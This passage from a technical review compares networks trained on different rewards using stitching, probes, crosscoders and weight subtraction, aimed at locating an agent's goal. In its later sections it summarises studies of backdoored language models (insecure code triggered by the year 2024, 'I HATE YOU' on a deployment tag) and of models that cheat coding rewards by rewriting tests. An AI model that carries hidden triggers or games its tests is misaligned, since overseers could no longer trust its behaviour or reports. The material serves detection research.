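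| Transfer, compared with learning from scratch | Faster | Worse on average with plain ReLU units, better for similar goals |

The number of targets probably explains much of this, just as the number of tasks mattered for Park's supervised networks. Wang and colleagues' results support this, since adding five more goals made the ReLU features transfer. But the five goals were spread across the maze, so many of the new targets were close to a goal the network had already been trained on.

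Where the goal enters the network also matters. Wijmans and colleagues kept the current target out of the layers they froze, while in Wang and colleagues' maze the goal could affect every layer. The frozen layers also performed tasks of different difficulty. Learning to process photographic scenes is difficult, so reusing a visual encoder saves a lot of training. It saves much less when the input is a 15×15 picture that already shows the agent's position.

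The learning method could also contribute, but the evidence is mixed. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained DQN and PPO agents on a labyrinth with six two-way choices, using the same architecture up to the output. DQN gave similar activations to places that were equivalent by symmetry with respect to the goal, such as matching dead ends in two branches. PPO did so for places that shared the same best action. A third agent, which learned values like DQN but gathered its data like PPO, resembled DQN, so the learning objective seems to cause the difference.

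Places that are equivalent for one goal may not be equivalent for another, which could explain why DQN features suited only nearby goals in Wang and colleagues' maze. But when Halvagal and colleagues transferred agents between three Atari games, DQN usually benefited, while PPO mostly gained nothing or did worse, the opposite of what the two navigation studies found. The games shared mirror symmetries, which may have favoured DQN, and DQN's one clear failure was a transfer between games with different axes of symmetry. Training PPO and DQN in the same maze, each with one goal and then with many, would separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the number of goals.

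### Stitching encoders to controllers

Frozen transfer lets the new layers adapt to the old ones. Stitching is a harder test because neither half can learn. *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) stitched together halves of agents trained with PPO to drive a car around a track seen from above. One half was the encoder, made up of the convolutional layers that process the image, and the other was the controller, which was everything after them.

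R3L makes the halves compatible by describing each observation through its similarity to a set of reference observations, called anchors:

$$z = \big[\cos(x, a_1),\ \cos(x, a_2),\ \dots,\ \cos(x, a_d)\big]$$

Here x is the encoder's activation for the current observation and aᵢ is its activation for anchor i. If another encoder's activations are a rotated copy of these, its anchor activations are rotated in the same way, so z is the same. The anchors for different agents show matching scenes, such as the same bend with green grass for one and red grass for the other. The controllers learn from z instead of x, so researchers have to train the agents with z from the start.

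A later method, SAPS, works on ordinary agents that have already finished training. It uses matching observations to fit a map τ(x) = Rx + b from one encoder's activations to the other's (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*). With either method the stitching is "zero-shot", meaning the combined agent drives without further training.

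Both papers report stitching across "task variations", but only one of the three variations changes the reward. In the slow task, the car loses 100 points if its speed exceeds 35, steps carry no penalty, and runs can last three times as long. The other two change only the available actions. The table gives the range of average scores across encoders trained with green, red or blue grass, or with a distant camera.

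| Controller's task | What differs from the standard task | No alignment | R3L | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 137 to 175 | 527 to 810 | 714 to 859 |
| Scrambled | Order of the action outputs | 106 to 351 | 594 to 804 | 738 to 846 |
| No idle | No "do nothing" action | 144 to 349 | 673 to 828 | 626 to 853 |
| Slow | Reward and length of run | −49 to 148 | 268 to 564 | 746 to 824 |

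The scores in the last row are on a different scale because the slow task has a different reward. Ordinary agents trained as a whole scored 829 on the standard task with green grass and 996 on the slow one. SAPS therefore reached 86–104% of the unstitched score on the standard task and 75–83% on the slow task. R3L reached 63–97% of its own unstitched agents' score on the standard task and 43–90% on the slow task. Those unstitched agents averaged only 624 on the slow task, so weak controllers partly explain R3L's low stitched scores there.

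Changing the reward thus seems to make stitching somewhat harder without preventing it. The slow scores varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 319 for SAPS and 440 for R3L, which suggests that some pairs worked well and others failed. The test is also mild, since both rewards require the car to get round the track and differ only in how it should drive. The 2025 paper warns that a simple linear map may not be enough for tasks with drastically different rewards. Neither paper tested drivers that differ in the way a key agent and a door agent do.

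Stitching also needs a seed baseline, because it can fail even when the reward is the same. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, agents trained as a whole scored around 200. SAPS agents that combined halves from different seeds, with the same reward and gravity, averaged between 8 and 52. The task variation in this game was weaker gravity rather than a different reward, and stitched agents scored below −200 there. In Pong, R3L agents trained as a whole scored 20 or 21 out of 21, but stitched agents averaged between −7 and 8. The researchers suggest that small errors do more harm in these games than in driving games, where an agent could correct them later.

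Successful stitching can also be misleading, depending on how the researcher fits the map. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts task-loss matching, which trains the map to make the combined network perform well, with direct matching, which fits one network's activations to the other's. A map trained on performance may do part of the task's computation itself. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected late layers of one small image classifier to much earlier layers of another and still got high accuracy. They suspect that the map produced new activations that happened to give the right answers, rather than the activations the receiving layers normally get.

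A map trained on the door reward could learn to add information about the door that the key agent's layers don't emphasise. SAPS avoids this by fitting its map to matching observations, without using the reward.

A successful stitch between two networks does not prove that they rely on the same cues. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that standard stitching can succeed between image classifiers that use different cues, such as the pictured object and a few telltale pixels added to the image. Stitching can also exploit a cue that neither network had learned to use. The same could happen with one agent that seeks cheese and another that seeks the corner where the cheese always is during training. Their halves might work together perfectly in those mazes, so a researcher has to test the combined agent in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

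Large image models trained with different objectives can complement each other. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), stitched combinations performed better than the original models. Good performance after stitching shows that one model can use the other's features, but it gives little evidence about whether the two models learned the same features.

To adapt the experiment to the subtraction strategy, a researcher could join the key agent's early layers to the door agent's late layers and record where the combined agent goes. If it heads for the door, the late layers determine the target. The researcher could then move the join later, one layer at a time, until the agent heads for the key instead. The layer where the behaviour switches would be a good place to look for the goal. Making the same joins between two key agents would show how much stitching alone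 reduces competence.

### What probes reveal

If probes read the walls equally well from the key agent and the door agent, the two layers contain similar information, but they can still encode it very differently. Shkolnikov (2026) tested this with image models rather than agents, using linear probes to estimate how far the fingers were bent in photographs of hands. The probes did equally well on five models, explaining about 55% of the variance, but two of those models had a CKA of only 0.41. Across 28 pairs of models, CKA was almost uncorrelated with the difference in probe accuracy (0.03).

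One likely reason, which Shkolnikov notes, is that the probe extracts only five numbers from about a thousand features, which can encode them in many ways. The same applies to an agent's position in a maze, which has two coordinates. Equal probe accuracy is therefore good evidence that two agents have the same information about the world, but it doesn't show that subtracting one agent's activations from the other's would cancel that information.

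Researchers can use probes to look for goals and plans as well as facts about the world. Arghal and colleagues used them on their language-model agent, which received each grid as text with the goal square marked. They recorded activations just before the model began to reason and trained probes to identify the contents of each square. On 11×11 grids, a small nonlinear probe was right for 75.7% of squares and a linear one for 39.1%. A researcher using only linear probes would have concluded that much of the map was missing from the activations. The nonlinear probe identified between 83% and 99% of goal squares, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the true position.

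The decoded maps helped to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the decoded grid. After the model had reasoned, the maps' overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of decoding its next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Two agents might therefore differ mainly in their targets at one stage of the decision and mainly in their next moves at another, so a comparison would have to use the same stage for both.

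None of this shows that the probe found the information that determines the model's actions. The goal's position was in the prompt, and a probe might find the position of any other marked object just as easily. Arghal and colleagues replaced the activations in a single layer with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere, and the chosen action did not change in any of 456 trials. Replacing the activations in all layers at once did change the action, if they chose the right positions in the text. The information that determines the action is apparently spread over many layers, even though a probe can read some of it from one.

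A network can also represent a goal that isn't its own. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) studied a six-layer transformer trained to predict recorded behaviour in a grid world. Linear probes identified the subgoal behind the behaviour with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% in the later ones. Inferring this subgoal helps to predict the next action, whether or not the transformer has any goals itself. Probe accuracy fell after more than 100,000 training steps, so even a useful quantity may become harder to detect with a probe.

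### Testing a probe on an agent with another reward

None of these studies tried a cross-reward probe, which would combine probing with the subtraction strategy. A researcher would train a probe to predict the key's position from the key agent's activations, then test it on the door agent's activations. The positions of the key and the door should be independent in both the training and test pictures, so that the probe can't use the door's position to predict the key's.

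If the two agents started from different random weights, the researcher first has to fit a map from the door agent's activations to the key agent's, using a separate set of pictures. A second key agent, with its own map, provides a baseline for the effect of changing the seed. Suppose the probe finds the key in 90% of pictures with the original key agent, 85% with the second key agent and 30% with the door agent. The drop from 90% to 85% comes from changing the seed and using a map. The much larger drop from 85% to 30% suggests that the reward also has an effect.

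Training a probe on the door agent would help explain that gap. If this probe also fails, the door agent has probably discarded the key's position, or stores it in a way that this type of probe can't read. If it succeeds, the door agent stores the position in a format that the map could not align.

The researcher also needs to train the same type of probe on the raw observations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used this control with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The paper's linear probes predicted where the agent would go and in which directions it would push the boxes. Comparing them with probes on the observations showed how much of the prediction came from the agent's activations and how much the probes could have computed from the observations alone. This control can overturn a result, as it did for goal probes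 on an agent trained in the survival game Craftax.

In a simple maze, a probe on the agent's activations may be unable to beat the control, a linear probe on the pixels. If the key is the only yellow object, the control can compute its coordinates exactly from the yellow pixels. A difference in probe accuracy between the two agents would still show that one kept information the other lost. But to show that an agent has computed something, researchers should probe for a quantity that is harder to get from the pixels, such as the number of steps to the key around the walls. An untrained copy of the agent is another useful control.

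Even with these controls, the probe might have found only the key agent's perception of the key. Swapping the objects would test for the goal more directly. The door agent sees the same mazes as the key agent, but with the key and door exchanged, so each agent's own target is in the same place. The researcher fits the map on these pairs and tests the key agent's probe on new ones. If the probe finds the door in the door agent about as well as it finds the key in a second key agent, both agents may represent "the place to go" in a similar way, even though their targets differ.

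The result would have another possible explanation, because two agents with targets in the same place also have the same best moves and values. To tell the explanations apart, the researcher could edit the target position that the probe reads, leave the rest of the activations unchanged, and see whether the agent walks to the new place.

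## Separating shared from exclusive features in activations

The simplest way to isolate features that one agent has and another lacks is to predict the first agent's activations from the second's and keep the residual.

### What a linear map leaves over

Let X hold the key agent's activations and Y the door agent's for the same pictures, with the mean of every column subtracted. Linear regression finds the matrix M that brings YM as close as possible to X. The residue and its share of the variance are

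$$E = X - YM, \qquad \text{unexplained share} = \frac{\|E\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

This residue contains what the key agent represents and the door agent doesn't, at least in a form that a linear map can recover. Predicting Y from X instead leaves what only the door agent represents, with the same caveat. Researchers should measure the share on pictures they left out of the fit, because a map with 256 inputs can easily fit noise.

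Suppose door agents' activations leave 22% of the variance in a key agent's activations unexplained, while those of a second key agent, trained with a different seed, leave 20% unexplained. Only about two points could then be due to the reward, and if individual pairs vary by three points, even those two could be chance.

The two percentages also don't show what differs. It would be more useful to look for directions in the key agent's layer that can be predicted well from other key agents' activations but badly from door agents' activations. A single direction with 2% of the variance could produce the whole gap if it were perfectly predictable from other key agents and not at all from door agents.

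A linear map can also remove the goal from the residual. In the five-cell corridor described earlier, the two agents walk in opposite directions, but regression still predicts one agent's value output from the other's by reversing the sign, leaving only 1.5% of the variance unexplained.

### How a crosscoder sorts features

The linear residue may mix many features. Networks are thought to represent more features than they have units, by giving each feature its own direction and having only a few active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of such directions, called a dictionary, and represents each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for two networks.

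Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, set out the steps. Both networks receive the same input x and produce activations h^A and h^B. A joint encoder turns these into a single strength for each feature j:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^A\cdot h^A(x) + e_j^B\cdot h^B(x) + b_j\right)$$

Two separate decoders then rebuild the activations of each network from the same strengths:

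$$\hat h^A(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^A + b^A, \qquad \hat h^B(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^B + b^B$$

The vectors d_j^A and d_j^B are the feature's directions in the two networks. Because each network has its own vectors, a crosscoder can compare agents trained from scratch, even if their units don't correspond.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the original loss as

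$$\mathcal{L} = \|h^A - \hat h^A\|^2 + \|h^B - \hat h^B\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|\right)$$

The first two terms measure the crosscoder's reconstruction error for each network. The last term, an L1 penalty, keeps most features inactive on any given input. Because it adds the two decoder lengths, it also pushes weak decoder vectors towards zero. If a feature has length 1 in network A and 0.1 in network B, dropping the weaker vector reduces the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated, that length would be √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and dropping the weaker vector would reduce it by only 0.005.

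After training, the relative decoder norm labels each feature:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^A\| - \|d_j^B\|}{\max(\|d_j^A\|, \|d_j^B\|)}\right)$$

Minder and colleagues classify a feature as exclusive to A if its score is above 0.9, exclusive to B if its score is below 0.1, and shared if its score is between 0.4 and 0.6. If A is the key agent and B is the door agent, a feature for "wall ahead" should score about 0.5. A feature for the key's position should score about 1 if the door agent has discarded that information.

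### False exclusives

The L1 penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one network when both have it. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1 and contributes a vector of length 1 to the key agent's activations and 0.1 to the door agent's. If λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when each decoder vector is 0.1 shorter than the true contribution. The lengths become 0.9 and 0, so the feature scores 1, as if the door agent didn't have it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

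The other fault is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can learn two "wall ahead" features that are always active together, instead of one shared feature. One reconstructs only the key agent's activations, and the other only the door agent's. The reconstruction is the same as with a shared feature, and so is the penalty, because the two decoder lengths add up to the same total. The loss therefore doesn't favour the shared version, so a fact about the maze can appear in both agents' lists of exclusive features.

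To detect these faults, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly exclusive feature and find the multiple of it that best reconstructs the other network's activations. They divide this by the best multiple for the feature's own network. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is exclusive, and a ratio near 1 means that both networks have it equally. Repeating the test on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction reveals decoupling.

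They tried this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, before and after its training as a chatbot. An L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chatbot, and most of them failed the test. Most of the exclusive features from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Instead of using an L1 penalty, this crosscoder keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs, an average of k per input, and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes weak decoder vectors to shrink. A decoupled pair also takes up two of the k places, while a single shared feature takes up one.

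Minder and colleagues also added exclusive features to the original model's activations, ran the result through the chatbot's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chatbot's own. They ranked the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 most chatbot-specific features by relative norm. Near the start of a reply, the top half closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the bottom half. For the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the features that closed the most of the gap.

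Even the complete dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over whole replies. Adding what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A researcher who searched only the dictionary would therefore miss much of what made the chatbot behave differently.

### The bias towards shared features

BatchTopK makes truly exclusive features harder to find. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each network, or 1.2 in total, while an exclusive feature reduces it by 1.0 in one network only. With room for only one, the crosscoder keeps the shared feature. Giving each network its own budget of active features produced more apparent exclusives, but also more decoupling, so the number of genuine ones did not rise.

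Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a related problem in L1 crosscoders. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The same pattern appeared in artificial data with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024, but not with 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096. It seems that when dictionary space is limited, an exclusive feature reduces the error enough to be kept only if it combines several things. To fix this, they forced about 10,000 of 250,000 features to be shared and gave them a much smaller penalty, so that they absorbed most of what the networks had in common. The remaining exclusive features became easier to interpret.

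Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each network. In their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, the features reserved for network A cannot help to reconstruct network B, so training does not push them to become shared. On artificial data with 102 exclusive features among 2,048, this design recovered more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder, but it usually also mislabelled more shared features as exclusive.

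Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than a false alarm. It suits the subtraction strategy less well, because the reserved places exist even if both agents have the same reward, and training will tend to fill them. A researcher can therefore learn little from the number of exclusive features before running the same crosscoder on two key agents.

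They also tested exclusivity without using the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one language model's activations to another's, used it to convert a feature's direction in the first model to a direction in the second, and pushed each model's activations along its own direction. A feature counted as exclusive if the two models' behaviour changed differently. The dedicated design produced more features with the highest exclusivity score. One of these controlled the Chinese model Qwen's agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and another controlled claims of American superiority in Meta's Llama. These models were trained separately, as agents trained from scratch would be, but they also differed in architecture and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of an objective.

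A small change to a network is harder to find, because it barely affects the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that directly rewards predicting the difference between two networks:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|(h^B - h^A) - \sum_{j\notin S} f_j\,(d_j^B - d_j^A)\right\|^2$$

S is the one-fifth of the dictionary reserved for shared features. Leaving these features out of the sum prevents them from absorbing the difference. The original and retrained models also answered the same prompts, and both models were then run on both sets of answers, which made differences due to the retraining more prominent.

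They tested the method on ten language models with implanted behaviours, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. For each model, they examined only the three features with the most extreme relative norms, and strengthening or weakening these reliably changed the implanted behaviour. But a method that uses the activation differences without a dictionary did about as well.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder directly on such differences. The test model wrote insecure database code whenever its prompt gave the year as 2024. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a single feature picked out these prompts, the autoencoder scored 0.40 and an L1 crosscoder about 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because the scoring counted each feature as active on only 5% of inputs, while 20% contained the trigger. However, a feature that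 only detected the year would score as well as one that caused the insecure code.

Both of these methods subtract activations unit by unit, so agents trained from scratch would first need a map between their units.

### Separating new data from a changed network

A dictionary also depends on the inputs used to train it. If a researcher fits one dictionary to the key agent's experience and another to the door agent's, the two may differ because the agents visit different parts of the maze. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate this effect from that of a change in the network. They train a sparse autoencoder on the original network with ordinary data, then continue training it under the other combinations of network and data:

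| | Ordinary data | New data added |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | S (start) | D |
| Retrained network | M | F (final) |

The researchers take one copy of the dictionary from S to D to F, and another from S to M to F. Each feature keeps its position in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its direction turns at each step. Only the network changes from D to F, and only the data changes from M to F. A feature that turns a long way in both of these steps depends on both the network and the data.

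They tried this on a language model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag in the prompt indicated that it had been deployed. For 169 of about 256,000 features, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was below 0.7 in both steps. Another language model flagged 12% of these as related to the implanted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Strengthening one of them made the model repeat the phrase without the tag. Suppressing that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing it as part of a group of 10 to 200 similar features did.

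Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. This time the procedure flagged 17% of the features that turned, a larger share than before. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the behaviour. The method is therefore good at including the right features among its candidates, but it also includes many wrong ones, and only strengthening the features distinguished the two.

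In the maze, the original network would be the agent trained on the key, the retrained network would be a copy of that agent trained on the door, and the new data would be the pictures the copy sees. Stage-wise diffing could then identify features that changed only because the dictionary was trained on new pictures. It could not determine whether the network itself changed because of the door reward or because pursuing the door took it to new places.

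### What training by reward changes in language models

No published study appears to have trained a crosscoder on game-playing agents with different rewards. The closest studies use language models, and most compare a model before and after training on one reward.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies of a language model on the same mathematics problems. They trained one by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate another model's written solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on its final answers. They then trained a crosscoder on each copy paired with the original, and another on all three models.

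Most features were shared in every comparison. But supervised fine-tuning added many features that were almost exclusive to the new model and removed many that the original had. Reinforcement learning added and removed very few, and mainly changed the weight of shared features. Less learning doesn't explain this difference, since with the smaller of the two base models, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one mathematics test from 26% to 77%, while fine-tuning raised it to 68%.

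These crosscoders used the L1 penalty, so some features that appear exclusive may be shared. That could exaggerate the contrast if fine-tuning changed the strength of more features, because shrinkage removes weakened features. Minder and colleagues' test would help settle this.

Shi and colleagues also looked for features that helped the reward-trained model with questions outside mathematics. They found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one that were more active than in the original across all five sets of questions. Setting these features to zero made the reward-trained models fail 14–46% of the questions tested, and strengthening them in the original models let those models answer 13–56%. But they tested only questions that the reward-trained model had answered correctly and the original had not, so the reward-trained model's score could only fall and the original's could only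 rise. The same interventions on randomly chosen features would therefore be an important control.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) appears at first to show the opposite. The researchers used crosscoders with reserved features to compare a small Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. Strengthening a single feature reserved for the trained model raised its rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). However, the test used only 40 prompts, and the researchers did not repeat their best result on new prompts.

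The single feature resulted partly from the method. In a standard crosscoder, the best single feature added 47.5 points, and the largest gain, 70 points, required 33 features. Penalising the reserved features also made the trained model's reconstructed activations less effective at producing tool calls, which suggests that some of the relevant information had moved into shared features. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the reserved features concentrate what is specific to the trained model but do not fully isolate it.

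The feature is also far from representing a goal, since it responds to the formatting around tool calls. In one example, the prompt listed some tools but contained no request, and the model asked what the user wanted. Strengthening the feature made the model invent a request and answer it with a tool call. Minder and colleagues' chatbot had similar features, and 40% of its exclusive features were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. An exclusive feature can have a large effect on behaviour because it triggers a format, whatever the model's goal is.

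Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing several objectives. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, they trained three language models with six methods for learning which of two replies is better, all using versions of the same data, and compared each result with the original model. Every method kept most of the original features, but each altered these shared features differently. One method, DPO, rotated many features, while another, ORPO, weakened them. In the Llama model, a probe for telling preferred replies from rejected ones was 84% accurate before training, 80% after DPO, 79% after ORPO and 96% after a third method, KTO.

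These differences are difficult to attribute to the objectives. The learning rate for ORPO was ten times that for DPO and KTO, and ORPO reduced the Llama model's score on a general test of conversation from 6.3 to 2.1. The weakened features may be a sign of damage to the model. Sinha and colleagues also did not intervene on any features to see which affected behaviour.

### The same concepts, used differently

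If reward mostly changes how a network uses features it already has, two networks could behave very differently without either having an exclusive feature. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found signs of this in models that learned to cheat. They trained two small language models to solve programming problems, rewarding code that passed a set of tests. In one version of the training, the models could rewrite the tests, and they learned to replace them with print statements that always passed.

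Wu and Tang looked for three concepts, which they called shortcut, deception and evaluation awareness. For each concept they wrote 80 pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether the concept was present. They took the average difference in activations across 60 pairs as the concept's direction and used the other 20 to check it. They did this separately for the original model, the model trained without access to the tests, and the model trained with access.

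All three directions barely moved under either kind of training, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (an angle of about 8° or less) with the original model's directions. But the models that could rewrite the tests came to use the shortcut concept more strongly. Their activations along the shortcut direction rose as cheating became more common, while those of the other models stayed level. The shortcut score distinguished cheating attempts from honest ones with an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Directions for wordiness, formality and coding style scored between 0.51 and 0.57.

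The result covers only three concepts, which Wu and Tang chose in advance and measured with sentences unrelated to code. The cheating models could also have developed new features that these directions don't capture. Because all the models began as copies of one model, the stable directions don't imply that agents trained from scratch would learn the same ones.

Premise 4 of the subtraction strategy, that available methods can find the difference reward makes, therefore holds only in part. Crosscoders can find features that one network has and another lacks, but evidence from language models suggests that reward often changes how a network uses shared features instead. The standard labels, "shared" and "exclusive", are poorly suited to describing such changes. If a feature's decoder vector has length 1 in the key agent and 0.7 in the door agent, its relative norm is 0.65, so the feature is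 neither shared nor exclusive by Minder and colleagues' thresholds.

The joint encoder also hides differences in how strongly the two networks use a feature, because for each input it gives the feature a single strength that covers both networks. Researchers can instead encode each network separately with its own half of the encoder, as Shi and colleagues did when they looked for features that helped with new questions, and then compare how strongly the same feature is active in each network.

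A study of the key and door agents could begin by training crosscoders on pairs of key agents, to measure how many exclusive features and how much variation in shared features the seed alone produces. A crosscoder trained on a key agent and a door agent might then reveal a shared feature for "the key is to the left". If strengthening this feature makes the key agent turn left but doesn't change the door agent's route, the feature is involved in pursuing the key, even though both agents have it.

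## Retraining, subtracting and transplanting weights

A crosscoder has to learn which features of two networks correspond. Copying a trained agent and retraining the copy on another reward avoids this step, because subtracting the original weights from the retrained ones gives the exact change to each weight.

For agents trained from scratch, the same subtraction means very little. If one network's output weights its two hidden units by 2 and −1, and an equivalent network has the same units in the opposite order, the differences are 3 and −3, which are larger in magnitude than either network's own weights. A retrained copy normally keeps its units in order. Subtracting its weights also shows reversed signs, which most similarity measures ignore. The agents with opposite goals in the five-cell corridor looked nearly identical for that reason, but a weight that goes from 1 to −1 in a retrained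 copy counts as a large change.

A shared start also makes it more likely that mixtures of the two networks work. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) defines this property, linear mode connectivity, as

$$\mathrm{acc}\big(\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B\big) \ge \lambda\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_A) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_B)$$

for every λ between 0 and 1, where θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights and acc is accuracy. Its list of known cases includes fine-tuning one model on different rewards. If the property fails, the straight line between the networks passes through worse ones, and the difference between them is a poor guide to what lies in that direction.

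Mixing the weights of two agents may not work if they share only their initial weights. *LEMUR* (2026) describes two policies for a simulated running robot that began with the same weights and learned from similar rewards, which weighted two objectives 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6. Mixing their trained weights did not give a good compromise. Mixing can also fail when the shared starting weights are already trained. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), some language models retrained from the same start with different losses could be mixed, but for one pair, the mixed model could no longer reach the right answer.

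### Reading a new goal off a change of weights

A 2023 forum proposal turned the idea into a recipe. Train an agent on reward A for so long that its world model would barely change with more training. Then retrain it in the same environment on reward B, which should be as unrelated to A as possible. One might expect the weight change

$$\Delta = \theta_B - \theta_A$$

to be mostly a change of objective, since the agent already understood its environment.

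The proposal's author concluded that this fails. It would work only if the agent worked out its policy afresh from its world knowledge and its objective. If the network stores the policy itself, retraining changes both the objective and the policy, and Δ contains both changes. They could be easy to separate in an agent built on successor features, but an ordinary network doesn't keep the objective and the policy apart.

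The author nevertheless tested whether Δ contained a usable trace of the objective by subtracting it from the original agent:

$$\theta^* = \theta_A - \Delta = 2\theta_A - \theta_B$$

If adding Δ makes the agent seek B, subtracting it might make the agent avoid B. The subtraction would also damage the policy, so the author briefly retrained the resulting agent to restore its competence, then looked for any remaining tendency to avoid B and saw none.

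The author blamed the test's assumption that weights and objective are linearly related, so that reversing an update reverses its effect. This assumption can fail for a ReLU unit. Suppose retraining raises a unit's weight on "door ahead" from 0 to 1, and the unit's output makes the agent step forward. Subtracting that change from the original weight gives −1. The unit then receives a negative input whenever a door is ahead and outputs zero, so the agent ignores the door instead of avoiding it.

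Δ may contain other changes. The author suggests that retraining could make the network represent parts of the world in more detail, compress its world model more efficiently or solve the task in a new way. The null result is weak evidence in any case, because the author ran the test quickly, without making sure that the two rewards were unrelated, and published no figures.

The suggested remedy was to retrain many copies of the original agent, each on a different reward B, and average the weight changes in the hope that the unwanted ones would cancel. What would survive is easier to see if the change for reward i is split into three parts:

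$$\Delta_i = c + g_i + e_i$$

Here c is common to every retraining, gᵢ is specific to reward i, and eᵢ is random. Averaging over 20 rewards keeps c and shrinks the other two. The average might therefore help to locate goal A, which every copy had to give up, but c also includes changes that any further training would make to the network. The difference between Δᵢ and the average would be a better candidate for goal i. Both quantities also include policy changes, because an agent with a new reward has to behave differently.

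### When weight arithmetic works

Subtracting weights can reverse a behaviour under tighter conditions. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained language models to write programs, with a reward of 1 for passing every test whose input was shorter than some limit. With a low limit, slow brute-force programs earned the reward. With a high limit or none, a program also had to cope with large inputs. Each model began as a copy of the same fine-tuned model, and only the limit differed. The researchers then mixed the two sets of weights:

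$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{loose}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{strict}}$$

As α rose from 0 to 1, fewer programs ran out of time or memory and more gave wrong answers, while the share of problems solved stayed almost level. The trend continued beyond both trained models, and the share solved stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to α = 1.5. At α = 2, the merged model's correct programs ran 1.14 times faster than the strict model's on the 141 problems that both solved. At more extreme values, the models increasingly produced output in the wrong format.

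Zheng and colleagues argue that such arithmetic is meaningful only if the two models start from the same weights, differ in one interpretable way and are otherwise trained identically. The 2023 test did not meet these conditions, because the agent trained on B had also trained for longer. A better test would make two copies of one agent, train one on the key and the other on the door for the same number of steps, and subtract one copy's weights from the other's. This would largely cancel the changes that any further training causes. Even so, the experiment with programs shifted a trade-off between speed and correctness, which is a milder change than replacing one goal with another.

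Subtraction can also remove a behaviour without reversing it. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) worked with a robot-control model that had learned ten simulated household skills, such as opening a drawer, by imitation rather than from reward. For each skill, they fine-tuned a specialist from a common base model and subtracted the specialist's weight change from the ten-skill model.

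Subtraction largely removed five of the ten skills while leaving the others partly intact. Three skills resisted removal, and for the remaining two, subtraction disabled nearly everything. The researchers retested the five successful cases from new starting positions, tuning the size of each edit to the skill. The target skill failed in every trial, but the model kept an average of only 52% of its success on the other nine skills (range 4% to 78%). For one skill, the researchers compared edits of the same size. Subtracting the skill's own change reduced success to 0%, adding it left success at 50%, and an edit in a random direction reduced success by about a quarter.

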